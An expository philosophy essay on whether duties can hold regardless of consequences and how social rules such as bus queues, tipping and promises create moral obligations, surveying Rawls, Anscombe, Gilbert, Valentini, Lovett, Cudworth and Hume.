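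A threshold duty is stronger than a pro tanto obligation, which a modest benefit might outweigh. A judge with a threshold duty may not break it just because doing so would save more than one life, and even preventing several murders might not be enough to justify breaking it. In *Deontology*, Rawling contrasts this kind of restriction with the consequentialist view that a person may have to kill one innocent person if that is the only way to stop others from killing more.

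If the duty not to frame an innocent man has a threshold, the judge need not let a million people die, but it is hard to say why the threshold should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred. Thresholds also have the strange implication that a judge who is one life short could put one more person in danger, and would then be permitted to frame the innocent man and save everyone else. Defenders of absolute duties avoid both problems, but they have to accept that the judge must let the million die.

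### A practice that forbids weighing results

Rawls argued that a judge or a promisor can rationally ignore results even if, as most people think, courts and promises exist because they make life go better. He distinguished between justifying a practice and justifying an action within it. A practice, in his sense, is an activity whose rules set out roles, moves, penalties and defences, such as a game or a trial.

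If a boy asks why J went to jail yesterday, his father will answer that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put one another in jail at all, his father will say that it protects good people from bad ones. The judge considers what J did, while the legislator considers what the law will achieve. A judge who convicted people because it would do some good would misunderstand the role, even though the role exists because of its benefits.

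Rawls used this distinction to answer E. F. Carritt, who had objected in 1947 that utilitarians would hang an innocent man as an example if a very cruel crime became common and nobody could catch the criminals. Rawls asked who would have the authority to do this, and imagined an institution called "telishment", under which senior judges may condemn an innocent man during a crime wave after consulting the chief of police, the minister of justice and a committee of the legislature. Nobody could easily check on these officials. Citizens would not know whether a convict was a criminal or an innocent victim, and they would worry about being next. Punishment deters people partly because they know the penalties in advance, but telishment would make penalties random and unknown until after people had acted. Rawls concluded that a utilitarian justification for it was "most unlikely".

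People who make promises similarly give up their freedom to decide later on the merits, so that others can make plans. Suppose a son secretly promises his dying father to deal with the estate in a certain way. Breaking the promise would not weaken the practice of promising, because nobody would find out, so if the son had to weigh results case by case, he might well break it. Rawls replied that the practice does not allow a promisor to plead that breaking his word was best on the whole. People have a good reason to want such a practice, because they sometimes want to ask for this kind of promise.

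Rawls thought that philosophers mistake the rules of a practice for summaries of past decisions, which a sensible person may set aside in an unusual case. Some rules are summaries of this kind, but someone taking part in a practice may not set its rules aside in this way. If a batter in baseball asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole, we assume that he is joking.

People can adopt a rule for its results and still forbid one another to weigh results when they apply it. A rule that ignores consequences can therefore be a human creation. Such a rule does not create an absolute duty, however. Rawls allowed a promisor to plead that keeping his word would have had extremely severe consequences, so the duty looks more like one with a threshold, which holds until the consequences of keeping it become severe enough.

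The case against telishment also depends on facts about how it would work. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) include the question of whether utilitarian considerations would "definitely" rule it out. Those considerations might not rule it out if officials were honest and could keep the secret forever. The judge's duty would then hold whatever the results of a particular case, but it would still depend on the results that legislators weigh when they make the rules.

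The judge may understand his role perfectly and still wonder whether to step outside it to save five people. Telling him that this would not count as punishment does not settle the question, just as telling a chess player that bishops cannot move straight does not settle whether to follow the rules of chess. Rawls himself says that someone who rejects the appeal to the rules is asking a different question, about whether to accept the practice. A court's rules can formally require the judge to ignore results, but this does not by itself give him an authoritative reason to comply.

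Utilitarians have trouble giving the judge a reason to obey the rule regardless of results. If they say that obeying always works out best, they are weighing results again, and the claim looks false in his case. If they tell him to obey even when it doesn't work out best, they can be accused of worshipping rules. Joseph Raz's idea of a "protected reason" may help. On this view, a rule gives people a reason to comply and also stops certain other considerations from counting as reasons in the usual way. But the idea needs considerable defence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It also leaves open which rules have this power.

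Rawls also doubted that many of our moral actions belong to practices. Torture is possible without any rules, unlike stealing a base, which requires the rules of baseball. Still, a group can accept a rule against torture that allows no exceptions, even though the group did not invent torture.

### Anscombe's missing lawgiver

Baseball has rules because people made them. Anscombe argued that talk of moral obligation also requires somebody to have made a law, and that most modern philosophers no longer believe in anyone who could have done so. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

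1. In its ordinary sense, "ought" concerns what is good or bad for something. We ought to oil a machine because it runs badly without oil.
2. In its special moral sense, "ought" suggests a verdict, like "guilty", on someone bound by a law.
3. The word acquired this sense because Christianity taught people to think of ethics as divine law.
4. A law of this kind makes sense only if there is a lawgiver.
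5. Modern moral philosophers have given up the divine lawgiver and have found no adequate replacement.
6. So their moral "ought" keeps its psychological force but has lost its sense.

Anscombe compared using the moral "ought" without believing in divine law to calling people "criminal" after society had abolished and forgotten criminal law. She believed in divine law herself, but she thought that philosophers who did not should stop saying "morally wrong" and use words such as "unjust". She noted that Aristotle had managed without the moral "ought".

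Anscombe considered several replacements for God as the source of moral law. She thought that nobody could be impressed by society in this role after reflecting on what its norms can be like. She rejected Kant's idea of legislating for oneself as absurd, because a legislator needs superior power over those who are to obey. She said that one might as well call every decision a majority vote of one to nil. Looking to nature for norms might lead us to eat the weaker. A contract seemed more promising, but people cannot enter one without knowing it, and she suspected that any contract implicit in our use of language would yield only formal principles of consistency, not a ban on murder.

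Anscombe's objection to society as a lawmaker differs from her objection to the self. A society has power over its members and makes laws for them, so she cannot say that it is unable to legislate. She objects instead that its laws may be vile. That is a good reason not to obey a society in everything, but it does not show that an "ought" backed by society would be meaningless. Her objection also requires a standard for judging the laws. She has one, because she thinks we can recognise that punishing the innocent is unjust without first asking whether it is "morally wrong".

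Her objection to legislating for oneself denies that such legislation is possible. A Kantian can reply that its authority comes from reason, not power. Irwin (2023) adds in *The Philosophy and History of the Moral 'Ought'* that Kant did not think a law needs a legislator.

Irwin's main reply is that Anscombe's claims are inconsistent. She holds that the moral "ought" once meant "required by divine law", that it now has only psychological force, and that the same concept has survived. If its meaning has changed that much, only the word has survived. If its meaning has not changed, then atheists who use it make intelligible claims, which are false because there is no divine law. That would be a form of error theory. If the word merely expresses an attitude, it is still intelligible, just as "boo!" is.

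Irwin also disputes the history. Aquinas and Suárez, who believed in divine law, distinguished what people morally ought to do from what a legislator obliges them to do. They thought people morally ought to obey God's laws, and they meant more by this than that God's laws require people to obey them. If they could use "ought" in this way, modern atheists may be able to as well.

Irwin doubts that "ought" has a special moral sense. In one example, Beth and Clara both tell Albert that he ought to look after his health. Beth's reason is that he wants to be a snooker champion, and Clara's is that his young children depend on him. Their reasons differ, but they seem to be saying the same thing about what he ought to do.

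This seems right, and it means "ought" can have a meaning without a lawgiver. But it does not show that Clara's reason would still apply to Albert if he did not care about his children. Foot asked for an argument that moral considerations give everyone a reason, and a point about the meaning of a word does not provide one.

### Whether ignoring results requires a mind-independent standard

A duty can hold regardless of results without resting on a mind-independent standard. The judge's duty not to frame the innocent could hold this way because a legal system forbids him to consider results, because rational people would insist on such a rule, because God commands it, or because a mind-independent standard forbids the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that deontologists, who judge acts by something other than their results, can be realists, constructivists or conventionalists.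 It suggests that conventionalism suits them better than the kind of realism on which moral facts are natural facts. A mind-independent standard can also make duties depend on results. Moore's principle does this for every duty, and it is mind-independent if it is true regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

A person who says that the judge must not frame the man often also means that it would be wrong even in a town where everybody approved of framing people to stop riots. That claim rules out actual endorsement as the source of the duty, because nobody in such a town endorses it. This conclusion follows from the claim that the duty holds regardless of what the town accepts, not from the claim that it holds regardless of how many people die.

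A constructivist could still appeal to ideal endorsement and argue that rational people would refuse to live under judges who might frame them. It is less clear that they would insist on an absolute ban. They might reason that each of them is more likely to be among the five people saved than to be the one framed, and the economist John Harsanyi argued that parties to a social contract would choose utilitarianism. Even if a mind-independent standard governs the judge, realists still have to find out whether it forbids him to frame one man to save five people, or to save a million.

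## How social rules could create moral obligations

When a London bus can't hold everyone waiting for it, people queue and board in the order they arrived. In Rome, people don't queue, and the quickest get on. Lovett (2025), in *The Fair Share Theory of Conventional Normativity*, thinks that a Londoner who pushes to the front does wrong, but doubts that a Roman does. If only the Londoner does wrong, the queuing rule has given Londoners a moral obligation that Romans lack.

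Any explanation of this must also deal with rules that nobody should have to obey. Suppose bus queues in a third city follow an extra rule that lower-caste passengers must let everyone else board first. A theory that implies Londoners are obliged to queue should not imply that these passengers are obliged to wait, or should at least explain why they may refuse.

### Old principles and new facts

The simplest explanation is that a rule leads people to behave in a certain way, and their behaviour makes an existing moral principle apply. The rule has no moral force of its own. Valentini calls this the deflationary view in *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*.

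The idea that social rules can create moral obligations works best for cases like driving, which the American philosopher David Lewis analysed in *Convention* (1969). Drivers on a narrow road hardly care whether they keep left or right, as long as they all do the same. For Lewis, keeping left is a convention if nearly everyone does it, expects the others to do it, and prefers to do it as long as the others do. There must also have been a workable alternative, such as keeping right, and all of this must be common knowledge. The drivers need not have agreed on anything, or think that anyone *ought* to keep left.

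Suppose a driver meets an oncoming car, and they will collide if one of them keeps left and the other keeps right. Nine drivers in ten keep left, so her chance of a collision is one in ten if she keeps left and nine in ten if she keeps right. She already has a duty not to endanger people needlessly, and here that duty requires her to keep left. Where nine drivers in ten keep right, the same duty requires her to keep right.

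The calculation depends on what other drivers do, not on what rules they accept. The result would be the same if they kept left from habit and never criticised anyone who didn't. On the deflationary view, the rule matters only because it helps produce the behaviour.

A bus queue differs from the driving example because a man at the back would gain by pushing in while everyone else queued. A deflationist therefore needs another existing moral principle, perhaps that we should not take advantage of other people's restraint. A man who pushes into a London queue profits from the restraint of the people waiting, but in Rome people have not given up the chance to push, so there is no restraint to take advantage of. Lovett objects that independent moral reasons could not explain why duties vary from place to place, since "moral reality is not made of different stuff in Nanjing and Newcastle". But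 the driving example shows how one principle can produce different duties where people behave differently.

The caste queue is also easy to explain on the deflationary view, because no plausible moral principle requires lower-caste passengers to board last. A lower-caste woman might be wise to wait if the other passengers would beat her for boarding earlier, but her reason for waiting would be to avoid the beating.

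Opponents of the view that social rules bind us only through independent moral principles look for rules that bind us even when no such principle applies. In *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?*, Valentini (2024) tries three familiar principles: do not put others at risk, honour their legitimate expectations, and do not free-ride on their cooperation. A waiter who knows that a customer never tips does not expect a tip from him, yet the tipping rule still applies to that customer. Valentini's father-in-law once stopped at a red light late at night in a German village, although no car, pedestrian or camera was in sight and driving on would have harmed nobody. But Valentini admits that most southern Italians would see nothing wrong with driving on, and that the case gives her view only weak support.

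Valentini's campsite case is better. While you are away for the day, the Rossi family in the next tent use your barbecue, clean it and put it back, and you never find out. Valentini thinks this was slightly wrong, and that only the local property rule can explain why, because a perfectly decent society could have allowed harmless borrowing. A deflationist could answer that you expected people to leave your barbecue alone, and that the Rossis disappointed this expectation without your knowing, as a wife's affair may disappoint her husband's expectations even if he never learns of it. This answer works only if disappointing an expectation can be wrong when it does no other harm.

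Acceptance matters more directly in T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Its principle of established practices applies when people need a rule for some activity and there are several that nobody could reasonably reject. If a community generally accepts one of these rules, its members may not break it just because that would be convenient. For example, passengers could queue for seats or draw lots for them. Londoners have settled on queuing, so a commuter may not push in to save ten minutes, though a man taking a sick child to hospital probably may. The principle does not cover the caste queue, because the people it puts last could reasonably reject it.

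Scanlon's principle applies only where people need some rule, as they do when seats are scarce. It is hard to see why they need one for grace before dinner. At Oxford and Cambridge colleges, diners stand while someone says grace. A guest who stays seated seems rude, but the college could manage without any rule about sitting or standing.

### Committing ourselves together

If someone pushes into a queue, the people behind feel entitled to complain. Margaret Gilbert thinks other theories of social rules neglect this. In *Social Rules* (1999), she argues that Hart noticed that people feel bound by their group's rules but played it down. She attributes this feeling to a *joint commitment* that the group's members have made.

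In *A Theory of Political Obligation* (2006), Gilbert holds that a group has a social rule if and only if its members are jointly committed to accepting, as a body, a requirement that members do a certain thing in certain circumstances. People make a joint commitment by openly expressing their readiness to make it, in words or through actions that others understand, sometimes over a long period. None of them can then cancel it alone, and each has a right that the others conform to it.

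On this account, Londoners owe it to one another to queue because, unlike Romans, they have shown through years of queuing that they are ready to accept the rule together. But a group can also jointly commit itself to something vile. Gilbert thinks that members of a Mafia-like organisation have obligations to one another under its rules, but that these are obligations of joint commitment, not moral obligations, and that morality outweighs them. She would presumably say the same of a lower-caste passenger who had joined in accepting the caste queue. So the theory allows bad rules to create obligations and relies on morality to outweigh them.

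Valentini finds it odd to suppose that everyone who supports queuing has made a joint commitment. If someone accused her of violating "our joint commitment" by jumping a queue, she would not know what commitment they meant. The joint-commitment theory also seems to imply that a queue-jumper violates the rights of everyone who upholds the rule, including people who are not in the queue. And a visitor from Rome seems obliged to queue on her first morning in London, before she has joined any such commitment.

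Stahl (2024), in *Social Norms and Obligation*, tries to rescue part of Gilbert's idea. In one example, a lecturer proud of his bohemian looks is to speak at another university, where one professor strongly believes that speakers should wear ties. Stahl thinks the lecturer may ignore this belief, even if several professors hold it independently, and probably even if they find out that they share it. But if they tell him that their department has a rule about ties, he has at least a weak obligation to wear one. Stahl concludes that the obligation depends on the professors accepting the rule together, not merely on each of them accepting it.

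Many readers will share this reaction. But the lecturer does not belong to the department, so any obligation he has cannot come from a commitment he has made. The department's joint commitment may explain why the rule is theirs, but not why he should do as they wish.

### The good of being bound

David Owens's *Bound by Convention* (2022) starts from the idea that obligations can be good for us. A father may help his daughter out of love, but Owens thinks she usually also needs him to be *obliged* to help, so that his help is a point of loyalty between them. Rivals in a game similarly have an interest in being bound by its rules. These interests depend on socially recognised rules, because rules a family made up for itself would be less rich and less stable. Owens could say that London passengers benefit from owing one another their turns, as well as from getting on the bus.

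Valentini objects that people do not have an obligation just because it would be good if they had it. It might be good for neighbours to be obliged to be friendly, and the whole street might accept a rule requiring it, but it does not follow that they are obliged. Similarly, my life might go better if somebody owed me a hundred pounds, but that does not mean anybody does.

Owens replies that philosophers tie reasons too closely to valid reasoning. In a broader sense, a reason is whatever makes sense of an action. If it is good to be bound by a rule, we can make sense of a person who follows the rule because it binds her.

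Testini thinks this reply establishes too little. Some considerations justify an act without requiring it. If I miss a meeting to help a stranger carry a piano upstairs, the fact that I made him happy may justify my absence, but any number of such facts may still fail to show that I had to help. Similarly, the value of being bound by a temple's rule may show that a visitor is permitted to accept the rule and take off his shoes, but it does not show that he must.

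Testini then imagines two tourists who walk into a Hindu temple with their shoes on. One has no intention of respecting local customs. The other has accepted the rule and means to follow it, but gets distracted and forgets. If the rule binds only people who have chosen to accept it, then only the forgetful tourist has broken a rule that bound her. She would therefore be more to blame than the contemptuous one, which is backwards.

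This works for chess, where nobody is bound by the rules until she agrees to play. Owens says it does not work for families, where people can be subject to rules they never chose. Testini finds nothing in Owens's theory to support this. The example does not refute Owens if he can explain how the rule binds people who have not accepted it. But the good of being bound does not seem to explain that, and people resent the contemptuous tourist for how he treats the worshippers.

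Owens does not think every recognised rule serves something of value. But upper-caste passengers might say that their complicated duties give meaning to their lives. Testini, who has honour codes in mind, argues that Owens must probably also require that obeying a rule does some other good if he is to exclude such rules.

### Respecting what people are committed to

Valentini's agency-respect view explains the contemptuous tourist's wrong entirely by how the tourist treats the worshippers. She argues that people express who they are partly through their commitments, by which she means intentions that do not vanish as soon as they become inconvenient, and that we have a pro tanto obligation to respect these commitments. On her view, a social rule exists because people are committed to everyone's treating it as a standard, so breaking the rule fails to respect the people who support it.

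Valentini's theory explains why visitors should take off their shoes at a temple that requires it, even if the shoes are new and clean. As an Italian living in Britain, she felt that she should queue because the British wanted things done that way. The theory also implies that some rules bind more strongly than others. For example, it treats swearing in a sacred place as worse than jumping a bus queue, because swearing there violates commitments that are more central to people's lives.

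Valentini attaches three conditions:

- The commitment must be authentic. If people support a rule only because someone has coerced or indoctrinated them, it does not bind. One test is whether they would still support it on reflection if nobody punished those who broke it.
- It must be morally permissible. This rules out the caste queue, which denies that people have equal status.
- Respecting it must not cost too much. I need not give up half my time to help a friend build his house.

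Valentini argues that the theory does not oblige people to go to Mass just because they have Catholic friends, since Catholics usually intend their rules for Catholics. If they did support a rule that everybody must practise Catholicism, she argues, their commitment would be impermissible because it would violate other people's freedom of conscience.

Lovett imagines a Parisian who is committed to Londoners' playing rock-paper-scissors for seats on the bus. The commitment seems permissible, since the game is a fair way to allocate seats, and the Parisian may hold it authentically. Yet Londoners have no obligation to play, and wouldn't even if everyone in France shared his commitment. Lovett says you likewise have no obligation to wear red when you meet someone who is committed to your doing so simply because you look good in it.

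The cost condition does not help, because some Londoners don't mind how they get a seat, and you may have been planning to wear maroon anyway. Perhaps these commitments do create obligations, but tiny ones. Then social rules would create only tiny obligations too, and Lovett thinks that some are weighty. For example, in England, an aunt who keeps pestering her nephew about marriage owes him a heartfelt apology. Similarly, Klosko argues in *Obligations and Respect for Social Norms* that agency respect yields "strikingly weak" requirements to obey the law, and prefers to explain these requirements by fair play.

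Valentini's best defence is probably that London's buses are none of the Parisian's business. Lovett agrees, but thinks this is true only because our democratic rules leave the matter to Londoners. If he is right, social rules help to determine which commitments we must respect, so respect for commitments cannot explain why all those rules are binding. But if people have a claim to run their own affairs whatever the rules say, Valentini can keep her theory by adding that claim to it.

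Lovett also doubts that most people's support for rules deserves this much respect. In an experiment by Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, three-year-olds watched an adult use a bat to push a block across a table into a gutter. When a puppet tipped the table instead, the children told it off. They had picked up a rule without anyone teaching it, and Lovett thinks adults acquire the rule about queuing in much the same unthinking way. But for Valentini, people's support counts if they would stand by the rule after thinking about it, even if they have not yet done so.

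In *Must I Honor Your Convictions?* (2024), Katharina Nieswandt questions whether we have a duty to honour other people's convictions at all. Nieswandt imagines a neighbour who parades down the street every morning wearing nothing but the national flag and would like passers-by to stand to attention. This would be little trouble for them, and he means no harm. Nieswandt thinks they have no obligation to do it, and that if they had any reason, it would more plausibly be the neighbour's happiness than the sincerity of his conviction. Nieswandt objects that Valentini's theory cannot explain why a whole society can create duties by accepting a rule when one man cannot create them by having a conviction.

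Nieswandt also thinks the three conditions are almost empty. Valentini says a baker need not let a racist apprentice refuse to serve customers from ethnic minorities, because racism denies people's equal status. This verdict rests entirely on a belief in equality, not on respect for the apprentice's agency. Suppose instead that the apprentice cares about the environment and refuses to serve anyone with a plastic bag. One could say that the baker must accommodate her, that she has no right to impose her views on customers, or that the lost sales would cost too much.

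Valentini regards it as an advantage that people with different moral views can fill in the conditions differently. That is reasonable if she only wants to explain why harmless rules bind. But because the conditions are so flexible, respect for agency does not exclude the caste queue. The theory can exclude it only by taking a belief in equality for granted.

Nieswandt looks for the duty within the practice itself. If someone asks why he can't take a bicycle, "It's hers" is an adequate answer, and it appeals to the rules of property. Whether to have the practice is a separate question, as in Rawls's example of the judge and the legislator. The offside rule makes football livelier, but a player who scores from an offside position has broken it even if his goal would have made a dull match livelier. Valentini replies that the rule binds players because they have agreed to play football. That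 seems right about football, but nobody agreed to the rules of property before being bound by them.

### Doing one's part

The passengers in a queue might also say that they have done their part and that the man who pushes in should do his. In 1955, Hart defended the general principle that people who limit their own freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise have a right that those who benefit do the same. Rawls developed this into the principle of fair play, under which anyone who accepts the benefits of a fair cooperative practice owes something in return. Melenovsky (2017), in *Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity*, thinks that Rawls's version leaves out half of Hart's idea, namely that people who contribute to a practice also have a claim to its benefits. This helps explain why the passengers may complain on their own behalf.

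Lovett doubts that the benefits of social rules explain enough of our obligations to follow them. He has never been a waiter and gains little from the American rule about tipping, but he thinks it would be seriously wrong for him to leave a New York restaurant without tipping. So he begins with obligations that people have together. If a stranger is trapped under a log that takes five people to lift, and exactly five people are nearby, they are obliged to lift it together, even though none of them can be obliged to lift it alone.

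From there Lovett reaches the bus queue in six steps:

1. People have obligations together to achieve morally serious goals that require coordination. One is to distribute public goods, such as seats on buses, fairly.
2. Good intentions are not enough to achieve these goals. People favour themselves and their friends, and they can't keep track of what everybody else has received.
3. Human beings readily absorb the rules around them, so a rule in force is often the most reliable means to such a goal. Queuing tends to equalise waiting times, because people at the back wait about as long as those at the front already have.
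4. People who are together obliged to achieve a goal are together obliged to take the most reliable means to it. So Londoners are together obliged to keep up the practice of queuing.
5. Each person must do a fair share of what people are together obliged to do.
6. A fair share of keeping up a rule consists in adopting it as a standard for oneself and others, which includes following it.

Romans have no such rule to keep up. Perhaps they should start one, but until they do, they need not queue.

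To screen out bad rules, Lovett asks what would probably happen if a rule disappeared. If the goal would then be served less well, the rule is good enough to bind. This test may count too many rules as binding. Suppose that without the caste queue there would be a scramble in which lower-caste passengers never got a seat. The caste queue would then distribute seats more fairly than its likely replacement, and Lovett's test would seem to imply that those passengers are obliged to help maintain it. He could reply that the rule conflicts with other goals, such as treating people as equals. But the rule would still pass if the scramble served those goals even worse.

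Lovett thinks that completely pointless rules do not bind, such as the 100-millilitre limit on liquids in hand luggage, which he doubts does much for safety. He thinks that the rule of standing for grace does bind, because rituals hold groups together. He also thinks that people do not have to help with every useful scheme. If your neighbours set up a local radio station and announce that each person must run it for a day, you may refuse, because relieving boredom is not a serious enough goal.

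Lovett argues that a tax cheat whom nobody will ever catch has not done his share, even though he does not weaken the practice of paying taxes. His share, according to Lovett, was to adopt the rule as a standard for himself, and someone who had done that would not cheat. It is harder to explain what is wrong with a woman who spends her fortune on advertisements in favour of tipping but never tips. Lovett says that she puts herself above the people she urges to tip. This is a good objection to hypocrites, but he admits that it is separate from the fair-share theory.

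A further question is whom the queue-jumper wrongs. If his wrong is failing to do his share of what all Londoners owe together, he seems to wrong all of them equally. Valentini answers that the rule gives each person in line a right to her place. Standing for grace is different, because a guest who stays seated breaks a rule without violating anyone's rights. Lovett replies with the example of a dictator who will kill innocent people unless you obey his son. You ought to obey the son, but you don't owe him an apology if you disobey.

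On Lovett's view, we owe it to people not to foreseeably harm them by acting wrongly. A drunk driver wrongs everyone she endangers, but she wrongs the man she hits more seriously. Similarly, a queue-jumper especially wrongs the people who now have to wait longer. This explanation seems right for bus queues, and a deflationist could accept all of it.

Lovett's theory is close to the deflationary view. The obligation to distribute seats fairly does not come from the rule about queuing, which is only a means to fairness. The main difference is that Lovett's Londoners must uphold the rule itself, even when breaking it would do more for fairness. Likewise, a diner at an expensive restaurant should tip a well-paid waiter even though the money would do more good elsewhere.

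### Because it is what people do

These explanations may look too elaborate. When a child asks why she can't start eating yet, her mother says that it would be rude. She doesn't mention a duty to respect the other guests' agency. In *Doing What's Done* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Dale Dorsey argues that the mother's answer is complete. He holds that we have reason to do what's done because it is what's done, and that we need not trace this reason back to morality. Foot, by contrast, held that a man might be right to deny that he had any reason to do what's done.

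Dorsey imagines cheering loudly after a solo by the jazz saxophonist Sonny Rollins, who is grateful. The next night, Dorsey cheers in the same way when the pianist Glenn Gould finishes a difficult passage of Chopin, and the staff usher Dorsey out. He admired both musicians equally and insulted neither. He concludes that cheering was wrong at the second concert only because it was rude there.

Dorsey's concert example supports his point less well than he needs. Cheering in the middle of a piece by Chopin drowns out the next few bars for an audience that came to hear them, while a jazz audience expects some noise between solos. Valentini could reply that respecting an audience involves finding out what it wants. Dorsey has a stronger example in the foreign guest who passes the dishes the wrong way. Only a very sensitive host would feel that the guest had denied his worth as a person, but it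 still seems worth learning how to pass the dishes.

On Dorsey's claim, a Londoner has a reason to queue simply because people there queue. The claim is about reasons, not moral obligations, so it doesn't commit him to saying that jumping the queue is morally wrong. But it doesn't exclude bad rules. Where the custom is to let the upper castes board first, a lower-caste passenger would also have a reason to wait, though she might have far better reasons not to.

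### Which theories need a principle that no group made

One can test each theory by imagining that Londoners keep queuing but reject the principle that, according to the theory, makes the queue binding. If the theory implies that they would still be obligated to queue, it relies on a principle they did not make.

| Theory | What makes the queue binding? | Did a group make this true by accepting it? |
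|---|---|---|
| Deflationary view | Older duties, such as not exploiting others' restraint | No |
| Scanlon | The principle of established practices | No |
| Gilbert | People's power to commit themselves jointly | Apparently not, but it is not a moral principle |
| Owens | The good of being bound | No, though the good requires accepted rules |
| Valentini | The duty to respect commitments | No |
| Lovett | The duty to do one's share of what people owe together | No |
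| Dorsey | Nothing beyond the fact that people queue | Open to dispute |

Valentini looks for a moral principle because many philosophers deny that facts alone can yield an "ought", and she explicitly assumes that valid moral principles are not simply the rules people happen to accept. Melenovsky observes that utilitarians and followers of Rawls also treat their principles as valid independently of any practice, though utilitarians explain why a practice binds by its effects on happiness and Rawlsians by fair play. Whether every theory must do the same depends on whether each created obligation must rest on an earlier one.

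Dorsey could say that no principle underlies the reason to do what's done. But he also thinks that this reason exists in every society with customs, which raises the question of whether "people have reason to do what's done around them" is itself a universal principle. If it is, his theory also rests on something that no group made. Adams (2024), in *Moralism and Realism in Theorizing Social Norms*, questions the search for a single principle behind rules as different as those of queues, football and the law. Even if different rules bind for different reasons, it would not follow that any of those reasons came from a group.

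A principle can depend on minds even if no group made it. Scanlon's principle, for example, depends on what people could reasonably reject, which is a form of ideal endorsement. Valentini takes no position on what makes her principle valid, so constructivists and realists can both accept it.

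## Whether every created obligation rests on one that nobody created

Most theories of why Londoners must queue rely on a principle that Londoners did not make. According to an old argument, every successful theory has to do this, because accepting a rule can oblige people only if they already have some other duty. The argument has four steps:

1. If accepting a rule creates a duty, something explains why it does, and the explanation includes a duty that people already had.
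2. That earlier duty either comes from accepting another rule or does not.
3. If it does, the same question arises about the other rule, and the answers cannot go on forever or in a circle.
4. So if accepting rules ever creates duties, at least one duty does not come from accepting a rule.

Suppose a visitor from Rome asks why she should queue, and a Londoner replies that people in London also accept a second rule, "follow the rules that people here accept". She can ask why she should follow that one, and a third rule telling her to follow the second would raise the same question. Eventually the Londoner has to say something like "you should do your share", and mean that this would be true even if nobody in London accepted it.

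The conclusion is conditional, so it is compatible with the view that social rules never bind, but it is a problem for anyone who thinks that some do and that acceptance is the only source of obligation.

### Cudworth's ridiculous law

The English philosopher Ralph Cudworth gave the argument its classic form in *A Treatise concerning Eternal and Immutable Morality*, published in 1731, decades after his death. He was attacking philosophers who thought acts become just or unjust because somebody decides they are. Epicurus had traced justice to people's agreements, Thomas Hobbes to the laws of the state, and William of Ockham to the commands of God.

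Cudworth noticed that laws tell people to do things, such as pay a tax, but do not tell them to be obliged to obey. Suppose a king made a law that his subjects must obey him. If they already had a duty to obey, the law would add nothing, and if they did not, they would have no duty to obey this law either. Cudworth said that everyone would think such a law "ridiculous and absurd", and concluded that the duty to obey laws must be older than any law. He thought that God's commands, too, could not bind us unless it was already right for creatures to obey their creator.

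He also pointed out that orders do not bind us just because somebody gives them. The person must have the authority to give them, and even a lawful ruler cannot oblige people by commands that exceed it. If an act of will were enough to create a duty, it should not matter whose will it was.

In Cudworth's view, commands and promises bind us only through duties we already have. We always have a duty to obey lawful authority, and the king's command makes paying the tax a way of obeying it. We also always have a duty to keep faith, and if I promise to meet you at noon, turning up becomes a way of keeping faith. This view applies the deflationary account of social rules to every command and promise.

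In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) describes Samuel Clarke's similar objection to Hobbes. Hobbes held that subjects must obey the sovereign because they have agreed to. Clarke asked why they must keep the agreement. If a law of nature requires it, people have at least one duty before there is any sovereign, and Clarke thought they would then have others, such as a duty of goodwill towards one another. That last step doesn't follow, since someone could hold that keeping agreements is our only natural duty, but Hobbes would still need that one duty.

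Hobbes's other answer was that God's authority rests on irresistible power. Korsgaard reads him as saying the same about the sovereign. She objects that a criminal who escaped punishment would then have done nothing wrong, because the sovereign evidently lacked the power to punish him. So power does not seem to explain authority. If we explain authority by consent or gratitude instead, we have to say why either one obliges us.

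### What binds people to keep a promise

Cudworth assumed that we have a natural duty to keep our promises. Hume denied this in *Of the obligation of promises* (1740), where he called promises "human inventions".

Hume asked what happens in a person's mind when she says "I promise" that could oblige her. A decision alone does not bind her. She need not want to do what she promises, since people can promise to do things they openly dislike. Nor does she will the act itself, because the act lies in the future and the will affects only what she does now. The only option left is that she wills the obligation into existence, which Hume thought absurd. In his view, we say we have an obligation to do something when failing to do it displeases us in a certain way, and nobody can change what displeases people just by willing it. He compared this supposed power of promises to transubstantiation, in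 which a priest's words are meant to turn bread into the body of Christ.

Hume explained promises with an example of two farmers. Your corn is ripe today and mine will be ripe tomorrow, so we would both gain if I helped you today and you helped me tomorrow. But neither of us cares about the other, and I expect you would not return the favour. I leave you to work alone, you do the same to me, and we both lose our harvests. People solve this problem by inventing a form of words, such as "I promise". Anyone who says it and then breaks his word can expect that nobody will trust him again, so he has a selfish reason to keep it. Later, people also come to disapprove of breaking promises, partly because it harms the public and partly because teachers and politicians encourage them to.

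Hume found support for this in the odd exceptions people make. A man who says "I promise" while secretly intending not to be bound is bound anyway, but one who is obviously joking is not. A badly wounded man who promises a surgeon a fee has to pay it, but a man who promises money to a robber does not, although both promised out of fear. Hume thought these exceptions make sense if people invented promising for their own convenience, but not if the obligation comes naturally from an act of will.

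The cases of the surgeon and the robber are weaker evidence against Cudworth, who did not think that the will creates the obligation. Perhaps our natural duty to keep faith covers only promises that the other person can fairly hold us to, which would include the promise to the surgeon but not the one to the robber.

The invention explains why most people keep most promises. It may not explain why the son in Rawls's example should keep the secret promise he made to his dying father. Nobody will find out if he breaks it, so he won't lose anyone's trust, and self-interest does not bind him. For the same reason, he won't face the disapproval other people would feel if they knew.

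In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), Hume asked philosophers who said we must obey the government because we promised to why we must keep our word. He thought the only good answer was that society could not do without promises. But society cannot do without government either, so we can explain the duty to obey it directly, without the promise. This is a good objection to basing government on a promise, but it leaves open why the son should do what society needs, especially when breaking one secret promise would do society no harm.

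If Hume replied that everyone has a duty to serve society's needs, he would be relying on a duty that nobody created, as Cudworth predicted. But he could say instead that being obliged *consists in* people disapproving, in the right way, of those who fail to act. The son would then be obliged because people do disapprove of sons who break such promises, and his obligation would not depend on an earlier duty.

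### Explaining a duty without citing a duty

Such an answer can work only if a duty can be explained without citing another one. Valentini assumes that this is impossible when she objects to Owens's theory. In Testini's words, "Only an obligation can ground an obligation." Schroeder (2005) argues in *Cudworth and Normative Explanations* that many philosophers make this assumption without noticing, and that it may well be false.

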